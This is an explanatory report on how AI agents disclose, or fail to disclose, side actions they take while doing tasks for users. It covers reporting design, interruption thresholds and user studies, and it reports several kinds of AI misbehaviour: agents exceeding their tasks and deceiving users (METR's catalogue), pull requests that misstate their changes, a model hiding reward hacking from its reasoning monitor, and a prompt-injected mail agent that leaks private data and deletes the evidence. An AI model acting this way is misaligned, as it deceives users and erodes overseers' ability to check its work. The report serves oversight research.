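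Agents also seem more likely to report a problem when it concerns something the user wrote. The researchers replaced some of the dangers with ordinary limits, such as a budget, and stated them in the user's instruction. V4.1-Flash often exceeded the limit, but in about 62 per cent of those cases it named the limit in its final message. In one, it booked a climbing course for Mia that cost more than her credit and added, "There's a £15 shortfall to sort out." An agent booking the Leeds trip would probably mention a fare above £60 for the same reason. Few users would think to write "and don't start any subscriptions", so the agent has no similar instruction to prompt it to mention the railcard.

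### Agents that conceal what they did

Some agents deceive people about their side actions rather than just failing to mention them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

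These counts don't show how common such behaviour is. METR picked the 18 most interesting incidents from its own tests. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies supplied the remaining 2 anonymously. The finding about logs also partly reflects how incidents are found, since an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear in a catalogue. Still, the 5 cases show that reading an agent's account carefully is not always a sufficient check.

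### Descriptions of code changes

Researchers can measure misreporting in ordinary programming work because the software stores the changes separately from the agent's description of them. A coding agent typically submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes with a written explanation. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Software scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the agent had altered the types of file it mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task.

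By this measure, 1.7 per cent of the descriptions matched the changes badly. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. The researchers then classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4 per cent, the description claimed changes the agent had not made. In 22.0 per cent it understated the scope of the changes, and in 18.8 per cent it contained only generic or unfinished text.

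Understated scope is the type of mismatch closest to an unreported side action. It was the most common problem for Cursor (52.8 per cent of its mismatches) and for pull requests that reorganised existing code (40.5 per cent). Many of the invented changes may have a fairly innocent explanation. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for pull requests that contain no changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some agents had probably described a plan and never carried it out.

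The overall rate is low, but the scoring was crude. In a check against 600 requests that people had labelled, it missed 45 per cent of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the requests it flagged were not clear mismatches. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is also reassuring, since it found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their changes. But neither method is well suited to finding a single unrequested change. A description that accurately covers 200 changed lines and omits one altered security setting would still look very close in meaning to the code as a whole.

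Maintainers accepted 28.3 per cent of the badly described requests and 80.0 per cent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, or the code in those requests may have been worse. Either way, the reviewers could look at the actual changes, which the Leeds traveller would not be able to do.

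### Training a model to confess

Companies can also try to make the agent's account more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. After the model answers a request, it receives a further instruction to write a confession, a separate report listing the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

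The method depends on rewarding the answer and the confession separately. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a score, and gradually learns to produce answers that score well. If one score covered both the answer and the confession, admitting a shortcut could lower that score. OpenAI therefore used a separate judge that scored only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. This score never affected the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated and admitted it kept any reward it had gained by cheating and received more for the admission.

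Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this should favour honesty even though a model can fool the judge. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests. Tricking them pays better. In the confession, let *h* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty pays better whenever

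*h* > *d*.

An admission is usually easy to verify because the model can point to what it did, so *h* should be high. This argument is weaker for side actions, because the judge has to search the whole run to reject a claim that there were none. If it rarely finds anything, *d* will be high as well.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in 40 per cent of answers, for example, it failed to confess in 11 per cent of those.

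Another experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which the judge increasingly accepted. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

Almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. Confession training therefore seems to help most with things an agent knows and would otherwise leave out, but it wouldn't reveal a card that the agent saved unknowingly.

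The confession format is also a poor fit for side actions. A confession is organised around instructions, and starting a railcard trial breaks none of the instructions in "Book me a train to Leeds on Thursday for under £60", unless the model infers that the user wanted no extras. Barak and colleagues recognise more generally that a model may answer honestly but leave out what nobody thought to ask. An agent's report could instead list everything the agent changed, bought or disclosed, with the part of the request, if any, that called for each item. OpenAI has not tested this version and describes the original as a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power.

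### When training discourages openness

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, illustrates the opposite risk. It describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with "reward hacking", or gaming the grader, became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of the behaviour increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

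In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline in openness.

This result concerned written reasoning, not reports to users, and the run was not part of any released model. But reports could come under similar pressure. Suppose users rate a summary lower when it begins with four things they did not ask for, and the company trains its agent on those ratings. The agent could improve its score by taking fewer side actions or by mentioning fewer of them. A company that wants honest summaries should therefore rate the report separately from the work, as OpenAI did with confessions.

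### Building the disclosure from other records

Software can compile a state difference, a list of what changed between the start and end of the run, without relying on the agent's honesty. Because the agent doesn't write this list, it can't omit anything from it. The list also includes changes the agent didn't know it had made, such as saving a payment card by leaving a pre-ticked box checked.

However, a state difference covers only the places the software can inspect. The railcard trial exists on the railcard company's computers, so the software needs access to the user's account there or has to find the confirmation email. Comparing two moments also misses anything done and undone between them, such as a file the agent created and then deleted. Nor does it show who made a change. If the user edited the calendar while the agent was working, the user's edits would appear alongside the agent's.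 A browser also changes dozens of small things in any session, including its history and cookies, so a designer has to decide which to leave out of the user's report.

The most serious gap is information the agent passes on, such as a phone number, because sharing it changes nothing on the user's side. Reading a private document leaves no change either.

Records from the services involved can fill some of these gaps. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the booking site's log showed what each agent had booked, regardless of what the agent wrote afterwards. A signed receipt is a record of this kind that the user can check. A ticket seller may not share its logs, but the user's own browser could keep a copy of each form the agent submitted, including the phone number.

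Such records don't identify what the user would object to. The log for Mei Lin's booking shows an ordinary spa session, and the researchers could tell from it that the session was harmful only because they had written a rule for that task in advance.

State differences also don't explain why the agent made a change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that pull requests rejected for poor design often came without an explanation, so reviewers had to work out the agent's reasons themselves. It recommends attaching a card with the agent's plan, main assumptions, alternatives and known weak points. In the Leeds example, a state difference would show a new subscription but not that it had reduced the fare from £81 to £54. A user who saw only the subscription might cancel it and then travel on an invalid ticket.

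### Comparing the two accounts of the Leeds trip

The agent can explain its actions, and other records can show whether it took them, so a disclosure could draw on both. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) tests whether language models can spot inaccurate descriptions of code changes. It includes instructions to look for important changes that the description doesn't mention and for claims that the changes don't support. These instructions would also suit checking an agent's account against the other records.

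Suppose the agent reports, "Booked the 9:15 to Leeds for £54 with a railcard discount. Moved your 11:00 with Priya to Friday so you can catch the train. Set a reminder to cancel the railcard." Software could compare this report with a record of what changed and with the browser's copies of submitted forms.

| Item | Agent's account | Other records | What the user should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railcard | A discount | A trial that renews at £35 a year | The trial and its cost, with the agent's reason |
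| Meeting | Moved so the user can catch the train | Moved to Friday | The change, with the agent's reason |
| Saved card | Nothing | A new card in the browser | The saved card |
| Phone number | Nothing | The number in the booking form | The disclosure, and that the user cannot undo it |
| Reminder | Set | No new reminder | A warning that the software found no reminder |

The agent described the railcard wrongly, left out the phone number, and said it had set a reminder when it hadn't. The comparison does not show whether the agent knew about the saved card, but the user can delete the card either way.

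If the records show a change that the agent didn't mention, the software should add it to the report. If the agent mentions an action that isn't in the records, the report should include it and label it as the agent's statement, because the agent may have invented the action but the records may also be incomplete. For example, an agent might admit to giving someone the user's phone number in a chat window that the browser didn't record. Leaving out that admission would remove the only trace of what happened.

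The agent's reasons need a similar label, because no other record can confirm them. The calendar can show that the meeting moved, and the timetable can show that it had clashed with the train, but neither can show that the agent moved the meeting because of the clash.

Matching the two accounts will also produce mistakes. Software compared two logs very accurately in the audit by Dai and colleagues, but both logs had a fixed format, and a summary in ordinary language is harder to match. One program might treat "a railcard discount" as covering the trial, and another might not. When the match is doubtful, the software should list the change separately, because reading a repeated line takes the user a second or two, while a wrong match could hide the renewal.

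## Which side actions should be reported, and when?

Software that compares an agent's account of what it did with other records can find far more changes than anyone wants to read. The designer has to decide which changes to report to the user, and whether to do so before the action, right after it, at the end of the run, or only in the log.

### What makes a side action worth reporting

Six properties give a user reason to care about a side action, though the support for them varies.

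| Property | Leeds example | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo | The phone number | Students' reaction to the email OpenClaw sent unchecked |
| Visible to other people | The moved meeting | The same reaction |
| Costs money | The railcard, once it renews | Bank customers avoided charges when alerts came in time |
| Exposes personal data | The phone number | Heavy users of agents rated exposure among the most serious failures |
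| Outlasts the task | The saved card | Interviewees wanted to know what an agent had left behind |
| Widens the agent's access | The saved card, if the agent can use it again | Mostly judgement |

None of these studies compared the properties with one another, so the case for reporting wider access rests on reasoning rather than on their findings. A new permission may do no harm when it is granted, but it makes further side actions possible, and a user who learns of it can prevent all of them at once.

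Whether to report a side action also depends on how surprising it is. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues imagine an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. They want agents to tell users about important side effects, particularly those that are surprising or violate social norms. But the same action may surprise some users and not others. Someone who buys a railcard every year would hardly be surprised if an agent bought another.

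OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a similar list of side effects, including spending money, sending emails, deleting files, expanding permissions and passing work to another agent. It adds that even generating text may technically use up the user's time and money. By that standard everything an agent does has a side effect, so designers cannot decide what to report from a list of properties alone. They also need to weigh the harm of a side effect against the attention that reporting it would take from the user.

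### A rule for when to interrupt

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked on a similar problem with LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to schedule any meeting it mentioned. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in the appointment. As Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explains, it chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. If *q* is the probability that the user wants the help, then

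expected utility of acting = *q* × (value if they want it) + (1 − *q*) × (value if they don't).

A matching equation gives the value of doing nothing, and the probability at which the two are equal is the threshold for acting.

The same reasoning works for disclosures if the action is interrupting the user and the uncertainty is about whether they would object to the side action. Let *p* be the chance that they would object, *L* the loss they avoid by hearing now and not at the end of the run, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The user pays *c* either way but saves *L* only if they object, so the gain from interrupting is

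*p*(*L* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*) = *pL* − *c*.

The software should therefore interrupt when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

*L* depends on when the user would otherwise find out. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) values an email alert by the loss a person avoids by reading the message now instead of when they next check their inbox. An alert is worth little if the user is waiting for the agent and it will finish in ten seconds. The cost *c* also changes with what the user is doing, and *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) describes ways to estimate it from data. If the user is busy, software can hold an alert for a few minutes in case they become free.

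LookOut let its users set the thresholds directly, and a designer could do the same without assigning a value to a colleague's annoyance. Any threshold still implies some view of *p*, *L* and *c*, so it helps to work through an example with numbers.

### The Leeds trip in numbers

The figures here are invented. Suppose a user who would object to a side action loses nothing if the agent asks first. If they learn of it only afterwards, they lose the following amounts, which include time and embarrassment as well as money.

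| Side action | Chance of objecting (*p*) | Loss if told straight after | Loss if told at the end | Loss if never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railcard trial | 0.4 | £1.00 | £1.00 | £35.00 |
| Moved meeting | 0.5 | £0.50 | £6.00 | £10.00 |
| Phone number | 0.3 | £4.00 | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| Saved card | 0.2 | £0.10 | £0.10 | £1.00 |

Suppose also that answering a preview costs the user 60p in time and lost concentration, an alert costs 20p, and a line in the end summary costs 2p. The next table gives *pL* − *c* for each kind of interruption, compared with waiting for the summary.

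| Side action | Gain from a preview | Gain from an alert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railcard trial | −£0.20 | −£0.20 | End summary |
| Moved meeting | £2.40 | £2.55 | Immediate alert |
| Phone number | £0.60 | −£0.20 | Preview |
| Saved card | −£0.58 | −£0.20 | End summary |

In the phone number example, a preview costs 60p and saves three users in ten from a £4 loss, an average saving of £1.20. An alert would not prevent the loss, because the seller already has the number.

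The same rule determines whether an action goes in the summary or the log. A line about the saved card costs 2p to read but saves one user in five 90p, an average of 18p per user, so it belongs in the summary. If one user in a hundred would object to a cookie from the ticket site, and telling them saved 50p, a line about it would be worth half a penny on average. That is less than the 2p it costs to read, so the cookie belongs in the log.

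The choice for the meeting is close. If moving it back immediately cost the user £1 instead of 50p, perhaps because Priya disliked receiving two messages, a preview would be the better option by 10p.

The railcard result is the least secure because it assumes that everyone notices the line in the summary. If only half did, the average loss among users who object would rise from £1 to £18, and asking first would be worth £7.20. With these figures, the agent should ask unless more than 98 per cent of users notice the line. People also approve previews without thinking, but asking would still be worth £3.60 if only half of them considered the preview properly. Under the same test, the saved card stays in the summary because so little is at stake.

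It is easier to decide whether to send a reminder the day before the railcard renews. Even if only one user in fifty wanted to cancel and had forgotten, the reminder would save an average of 70p per user and cost 20p.

The rule fails once the agent has shared the phone number. The loss is £4 whether the user hears at the end or never, so under the rule there is no reason to report it. But the user may want to change the agent's permissions, complain, or simply know who has the number. The summary should include any exposure that nobody can reverse, whatever the calculated loss.

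### When nobody knows how likely an objection is

Designers will rarely know *p* accurately, but this matters only if the plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold. For an alert about the meeting, the threshold is £0.20 divided by £5.50, or about 4 per cent. Almost any reasonable guess at *p* is higher, so the software can send the alert without a better estimate.

For a preview of the phone number, the threshold is 15 per cent. Perhaps 5 per cent of users would object if the booking form required a number, and 50 per cent if the field was optional. If the software treats the two cases as equally likely, the average is 27.5 per cent and it should ask, for an expected gain of 50p. If it checked the form first, it would ask only when the field was optional. The expected gain would then rise to 70p, because users would no longer have to answer questions about forms that require a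 number.

The agent's own estimate of *p* is unreliable because the agent usually acted on a prediction that the user would not object. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its automatic check also came from assuming consent. A separate model could estimate *p* instead, or the designer could set a minimum for some categories, such as 20 per cent for any new disclosure of contact details. OpenAI similarly says that its models should try to minimise irreversible harm from misunderstandings when the user's goals are unclear.

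### When small side actions add up

Several actions can each fall below the threshold and still deserve an alert together. Horvitz and colleagues covered this case by adding up the value of each message and comparing the total with the cost of one combined alert. For *n* side actions, the software should interrupt when

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *pₙLₙ* > *c*(*n*),

where *c*(*n*) is the cost of an alert that covers all of them. Suppose an agent does ten small things in a day, each with an expected loss of 5p. None justifies a 20p alert. Together they come to 50p, which is enough for a combined alert that takes 30p worth of attention.

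Horvitz and colleagues warn that this sum can overstate the value of a combined alert, because messages that arrive together often concern the same thing. For side actions, the sum may also understate that value. It matters little if one shop has the user's phone number, but if twenty have it, the user may get a steady flow of unwanted calls. Eight subscriptions at £3 a month cost £288 a year, but a rule applied to each monthly payment separately might never report any of them. The software should therefore keep totals across runs, at least for money, new permissions and the number of organisations that hold the user's details.

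Frequent alerts can also make users miss important ones. Bansal and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that manages someone's social media and reports every draft and schedule change. Among dozens of updates, the user overlooks one saying that the agent has rescheduled a post, which then coincides with a sensitive industry event and causes a backlash. Because users habituate to alerts, *c* should include the attention that each alert takes away from later ones, and a designer who counts only the few seconds of reading will send too many.

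### What developers require in writing

Most of the "Control and communicate side effects" section in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* is about control. It says models should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps that are easy to reverse, ideally by the assistant rather than the user. The communication it describes happens mainly before the model acts. In one example, a user asks for a clean-up of old newsletters and promotional emails, and the model offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive emails instead of deleting them.

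The section says less about reporting actions afterwards. It suggests "documenting executed actions clearly" and explaining how to reverse them, as a precaution in case an irreversible plan fails or the system shuts down. It does not require a list of every action the user didn't ask for.

The document is much stricter about what the agent may do in the first place. The agent and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The agent may not go beyond this scope even for the user's benefit, and "no exceptions apply". If a wider scope would give a much better result, it should seek approval. On the Leeds trip, it should therefore ask about the railcard, however much it saved. OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in fixed fields, such as a maximum cost and a list of permitted tools, which would let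 other software check the agent's actions against it. OpenAI warns against a scope so narrow that users approve everything out of habit.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, comes closer to a rule on reporting. It proposes a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the agent less than approvals do and so can cover more actions. It also recommends that actions the user can review only afterwards be easier to reverse than those that need approval. This agrees with the figures for the Leeds trip, where the phone number needed a preview and the saved card did not. The paper does not explain how users could find the actions most likely to be mistakes in a long ledger.

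Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome rely more on fixed prohibitions, which leave fewer side actions to report.

### What current agents report after a run

In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects apps and defines what it may do alone, and the dot can bring back results for review. Since late October, OpenAI has also been testing a feature that lets dots text some American users with updates that may be relevant to them. In its announcement of dots, OpenAI mentions no separate section for things the user did not request. A dot could present a train ticket for review without mentioning that it had also changed the user's calendar.

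Most of the protection comes before the agent acts. OpenAI's agents, called dots, ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

Payments get the most specific preview. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November, the user sees the merchant, items, total and selected card before a dot pays, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of its release notes, adds that Wallet hides the real card details from both the agent and the business, which would make a saved card much less risky. A railcard trial in the same basket should appear among the items, and the user, already reading the screen, needs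 almost no extra effort to read one more line. But OpenAI doesn't list a renewal price among the details shown, and a free trial adds nothing to the total.

Users have to open the record for a fuller account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro can run several agents in parallel, and users can open each completed task to see what the agent did. OpenAI explained that the earlier ChatGPT agent, which it has withdrawn, kept its browsing history and screenshots in the conversation. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describes that agent's trace as documenting all activity. Meta's audit trail for Muse is similar.

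Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that dots also do read-only research when nobody has asked them to. Comparing the system's state before and after would miss this, and a dot that found nothing useful might have no result to report. A weekly list of the accounts and folders the dot had opened would disclose this research without an alert for each one.

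### How to word a report

Little research has tested the wording of agents' reports, so this advice rests on judgement and on mistakes people made with other notices. A report should name the object, the recipient and the amount. It should state that the user did not request the action, and offer a way to undo it. Had Muse sent Robb an alert as soon as it agreed the pickup, it might have read:

> Accepted an offer for your keyboard and gave the buyer your home address. They are coming this evening. Your Marketplace settings allowed this, but you did not ask for a visit. *Cancel the pickup*

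"Handled a Marketplace enquiry" would also be true, but gives Robb no reason to open it. The third sentence matters because a user who sees only "allowed by your settings" may consider the matter closed. That sentence should also be accurate. If the software has only failed to find a request, "I found no request for this" is safer than "you did not ask for this", since the user may have asked in another conversation.

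An undo button should include a few words about its consequences. For example, "Move it back" sends Priya a second message, and cancelling the railcard too early could make the ticket invalid. If the user can undo only part of an action, the report should identify the part that remains. For example, the buyer would still know the address after the user cancelled the pickup.

### Things not done and nothing to report

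Users also need to hear about steps the agent didn't complete. An approved payment doesn't necessarily mean the order went through, and OpenAI advises Wallet users to check the merchant's confirmation. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* notes that a task may pause at an action that needs approval. If the Leeds booking pauses overnight, the fare may rise while the user assumes they have a ticket. An alert is worthwhile here, as with the meeting, because the loss grows while the user waits.

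When an agent reports that it found nothing, it should also report how widely it searched. "No fares under £60" could mean that the agent tried one website or ten. It could also mean that there was a £54 fare with a railcard, which the user might have accepted if asked.

A message that there were no side actions lets the user tell an uneventful run from one in which the reporting software failed. But the message can be wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 runs contain a side action, and the software catches 80 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other runs. It would report no side actions after 941 runs, and 10 of those reports would be wrong. A user who saw the message could therefore put the chance of a side action at about 1 per cent, down from 5 per cent before.

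The wording should make clear what was checked and what was not. "No other changes found in your calendar, browser or email. Railcard and shop accounts not checked" is better than "All clear", which would have the same effect as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI studies. This statement belongs at the foot of the summary, because sending it as an alert after every run would train people to ignore later alerts.

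### How a company could bury an unwelcome item

The interruption rule depends on numbers that the company chooses. A company that earns a commission on railcards could assume that few users object to them, and the rule would then send every railcard purchase to the log. The *Model Spec* forbids OpenAI's models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal of their own, but this doesn't cover the people who design the summary screen, who have their own targets.

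Fixed requirements are harder to manipulate than estimates. The summary could always include certain items regardless of the estimates, such as new recurring charges, disclosures of contact details, new permissions and anything that earns money for the agent's maker or its partners. Companies could also publish their reporting thresholds and let users lower them. Even with both steps, a company could still list an item under a vague heading, so the rules would also have to cover wording and position.

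A company can also hide an item by reporting too much. If the railcard is the nineteenth of forty entries, the company has disclosed it, but few people will see it. Ordering the entries by expected loss would put the railcard near the top, and putting the trivial ones behind one link would keep the list short enough to read.

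## How to measure whether users catch side actions

In the Leeds example, the choice between asking about the railcard and listing it in the summary depended on how many users notice a line in a summary, and that figure had to be assumed. A company with real users can measure it, but the easiest data to collect measure other things.

A study can ask people whether they trust the agent, are satisfied with it or understood its report, but these ratings may not show whether they caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, an error that the visible checks did not catch. Participants left 43 of these defects in the code, and in 34 of those cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when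 they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. A new display can also make people more confident without helping them find more errors, as happened with Magentic-UI.

A click on an activity log shows only that someone opened it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues timed how long healthcare staff kept a training page open after falling for a fake phishing email, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) calculates how often, how much and at what point users step into an agent's run. But a user who takes over to choose a seat may not have noticed the railcard they didn't ask for.

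Sensors can't yet reliably show whether users catch side actions. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and heart activity, and neither measure reliably distinguished the defects people fixed from those they missed. Time did distinguish them, at 10.8 minutes for fixed defects and 5.8 for missed ones, but fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference may not come from noticing alone.

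### From opening the report to acting on it

To be protected by a report, a user has to open it, read the relevant line, recognise the action as something they didn't request, and act in time. Suppose 30 per cent of users open the report on the Leeds trip and 60 per cent of those read the line about the railcard. Half of these readers recognise that they never asked for it, and 80 per cent of those who do cancel before it renews. The share of users protected is

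0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.072,

or about 7 per cent.

Researchers who give people the report in a laboratory and ask them to read it skip the first two steps, so they would find that 50 per cent recognised the railcard. The AgentTrace test worked much like this. Measuring each step separately also shows where a change would help most. The share of users protected would rise to 24 per cent if everyone saw the report without having to open it, but only to 9 per cent if everyone who recognised the railcard cancelled in time. Nobody can act in time on the phone number, so a test can only measure recognition.

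Dissanayake and colleagues traced a similar sequence in the 71 tasks that contained a silent defect.

| Step reached | Tasks | Share of those at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
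| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 (39 per cent). The most common failure was checking something irrelevant to the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it immediately. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on the screen but did not understand it.

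These errors were in the requested work, and participants had a written list of requirements to check it against. Users looking for side actions have no such list, so they may do even worse at the second step.

### When nobody tells people to look

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people notice side actions unprompted. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, and an agent set up to be compromised. The instructions didn't mention security. In one scenario, a malicious email made the mail agent send out private information and then delete the evidence.

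Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7 per cent correctly identified what it was. Yet 75.3 per cent had felt confident that they could notice risks from AI.

Most of the study's nine scenarios corrupted the agent's answer instead of adding an action, and the attacks were meant to be hard to see. Users should notice an honestly reported railcard much more often. The study is most useful as a baseline for what people notice when nothing draws their attention to the problem. The researchers also tested security warnings, which often made users trust the agent more, and concluded that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to verify.

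### Catching more by objecting more

A test needs two rates, because a user who objected after every run would catch every side action without showing which runs had one. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of runs with a side action in which the user objects to it. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of runs without a side action in which the user objects anyway. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring of AI as this kind of detection task, which psychologists analyse with signal detection theory.

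The theory assumes that each run leaves the user with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion varies from run to run, but is higher on average when there is a side action. The user objects whenever it passes a personal threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into standard-normal units, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the user can tell runs with side actions from runs without them, and 0 means the user cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, measures how suspicious the user must be before objecting. A positive value means the user is reluctant to object.

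Suppose a company tests two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, *H* | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| *z*(*H*) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.64 | −1.04 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Users of Display B catch 50 per cent more side actions than users of Display A, but only because they object more readily. They are slightly worse at telling runs with side actions from clean runs. If they raised false alarms on only 5 per cent of clean runs, they would catch about 36 per cent of side actions, fewer than users of Display A.

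Display B could still be the better choice. In 1,000 runs of which 50 contain a side action, it would produce 10 more hits and 95 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a hit saves £35 and a false alarm wastes a few seconds, but not if each false alarm makes the user cancel something they wanted. If a company publishes only the hit rate, readers can't weigh the extra hits against the extra false alarms.

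The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally in both kinds of run. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) states this assumption for its own analysis, but it may not hold for agents. The formulas also can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so someone who caught five out of five would score 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent.

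### A test with seeded side actions

Researchers can only count misses if they know what there was to catch. They can arrange this with seeded side actions, harmless ones that they plant in a run to see whether the user notices. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A test of two reports could go like this:

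1. Recruit people who already use agents, and have them hand over their own errands for about four weeks. Sessions in the OpenClaw study lasted about 45 minutes, too short to show how attention fades.
2. Describe the study truthfully as research on how people use agents, and obtain consent to withhold some details until the end.
3. Assign each person at random to one of the two reports.
4. Plant side actions of several kinds in a small share of runs. The agent might create a folder, add a calendar reminder, save a seat preference, or sign up for a newsletter at an address the researchers control. Use the same set for both reports.
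5. Leave the other runs clean, and use a state difference to confirm that the agent added nothing of its own.
6. Give no instruction to look for trouble. Record whether people undo the action, question it or complain, and how long they take.
7. Ask about the runs later, starting with open questions. Include some actions that never happened, to catch people who say yes to everything.
8. Reverse every seeded action, explain what happened, and let people withdraw their data.

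The variety in step 4 matters because some items are much easier to catch than others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed between 8 and 75 per cent of defects, depending on the task. Two reports tested on different items could appear to differ for that reason alone.

Steps 6 and 7 measure different things. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In four rounds per person, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to detect 91 per cent of these swaps, but 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of them. Nine people who had never objected at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Asking people afterwards can therefore reveal some noticing that their behaviour does not, but someone who noticed the railcard and did nothing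 will still pay for it.

Researchers need to ask their questions before they reveal the study's purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) asked people what they thought an AI assistant had been trying to achieve, and then revealed its hidden incentive. *SusBench* (2025), which planted manipulative design features in websites, asked participants before the debriefing whether they had noticed anything unusual. Some had seen the planted pop-ups but assumed they belonged to the website. One said that outside a study "I would probably not really blink at it". Researchers therefore need to ask separately whether participants noticed an item and whether they found it suspicious.

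Withholding the purpose is a mild deception, and other researchers have used safeguards that would suit this test. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants knew they would see AI-generated responses but not that some were deliberately false. An ethics board approved the plan, and the researchers explained everything at the end. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), which switched people to a chatbot giving bad security advice, participants also signed the real consent form after learning the truth. Anyone who backed out kept the full payment and had their data deleted.

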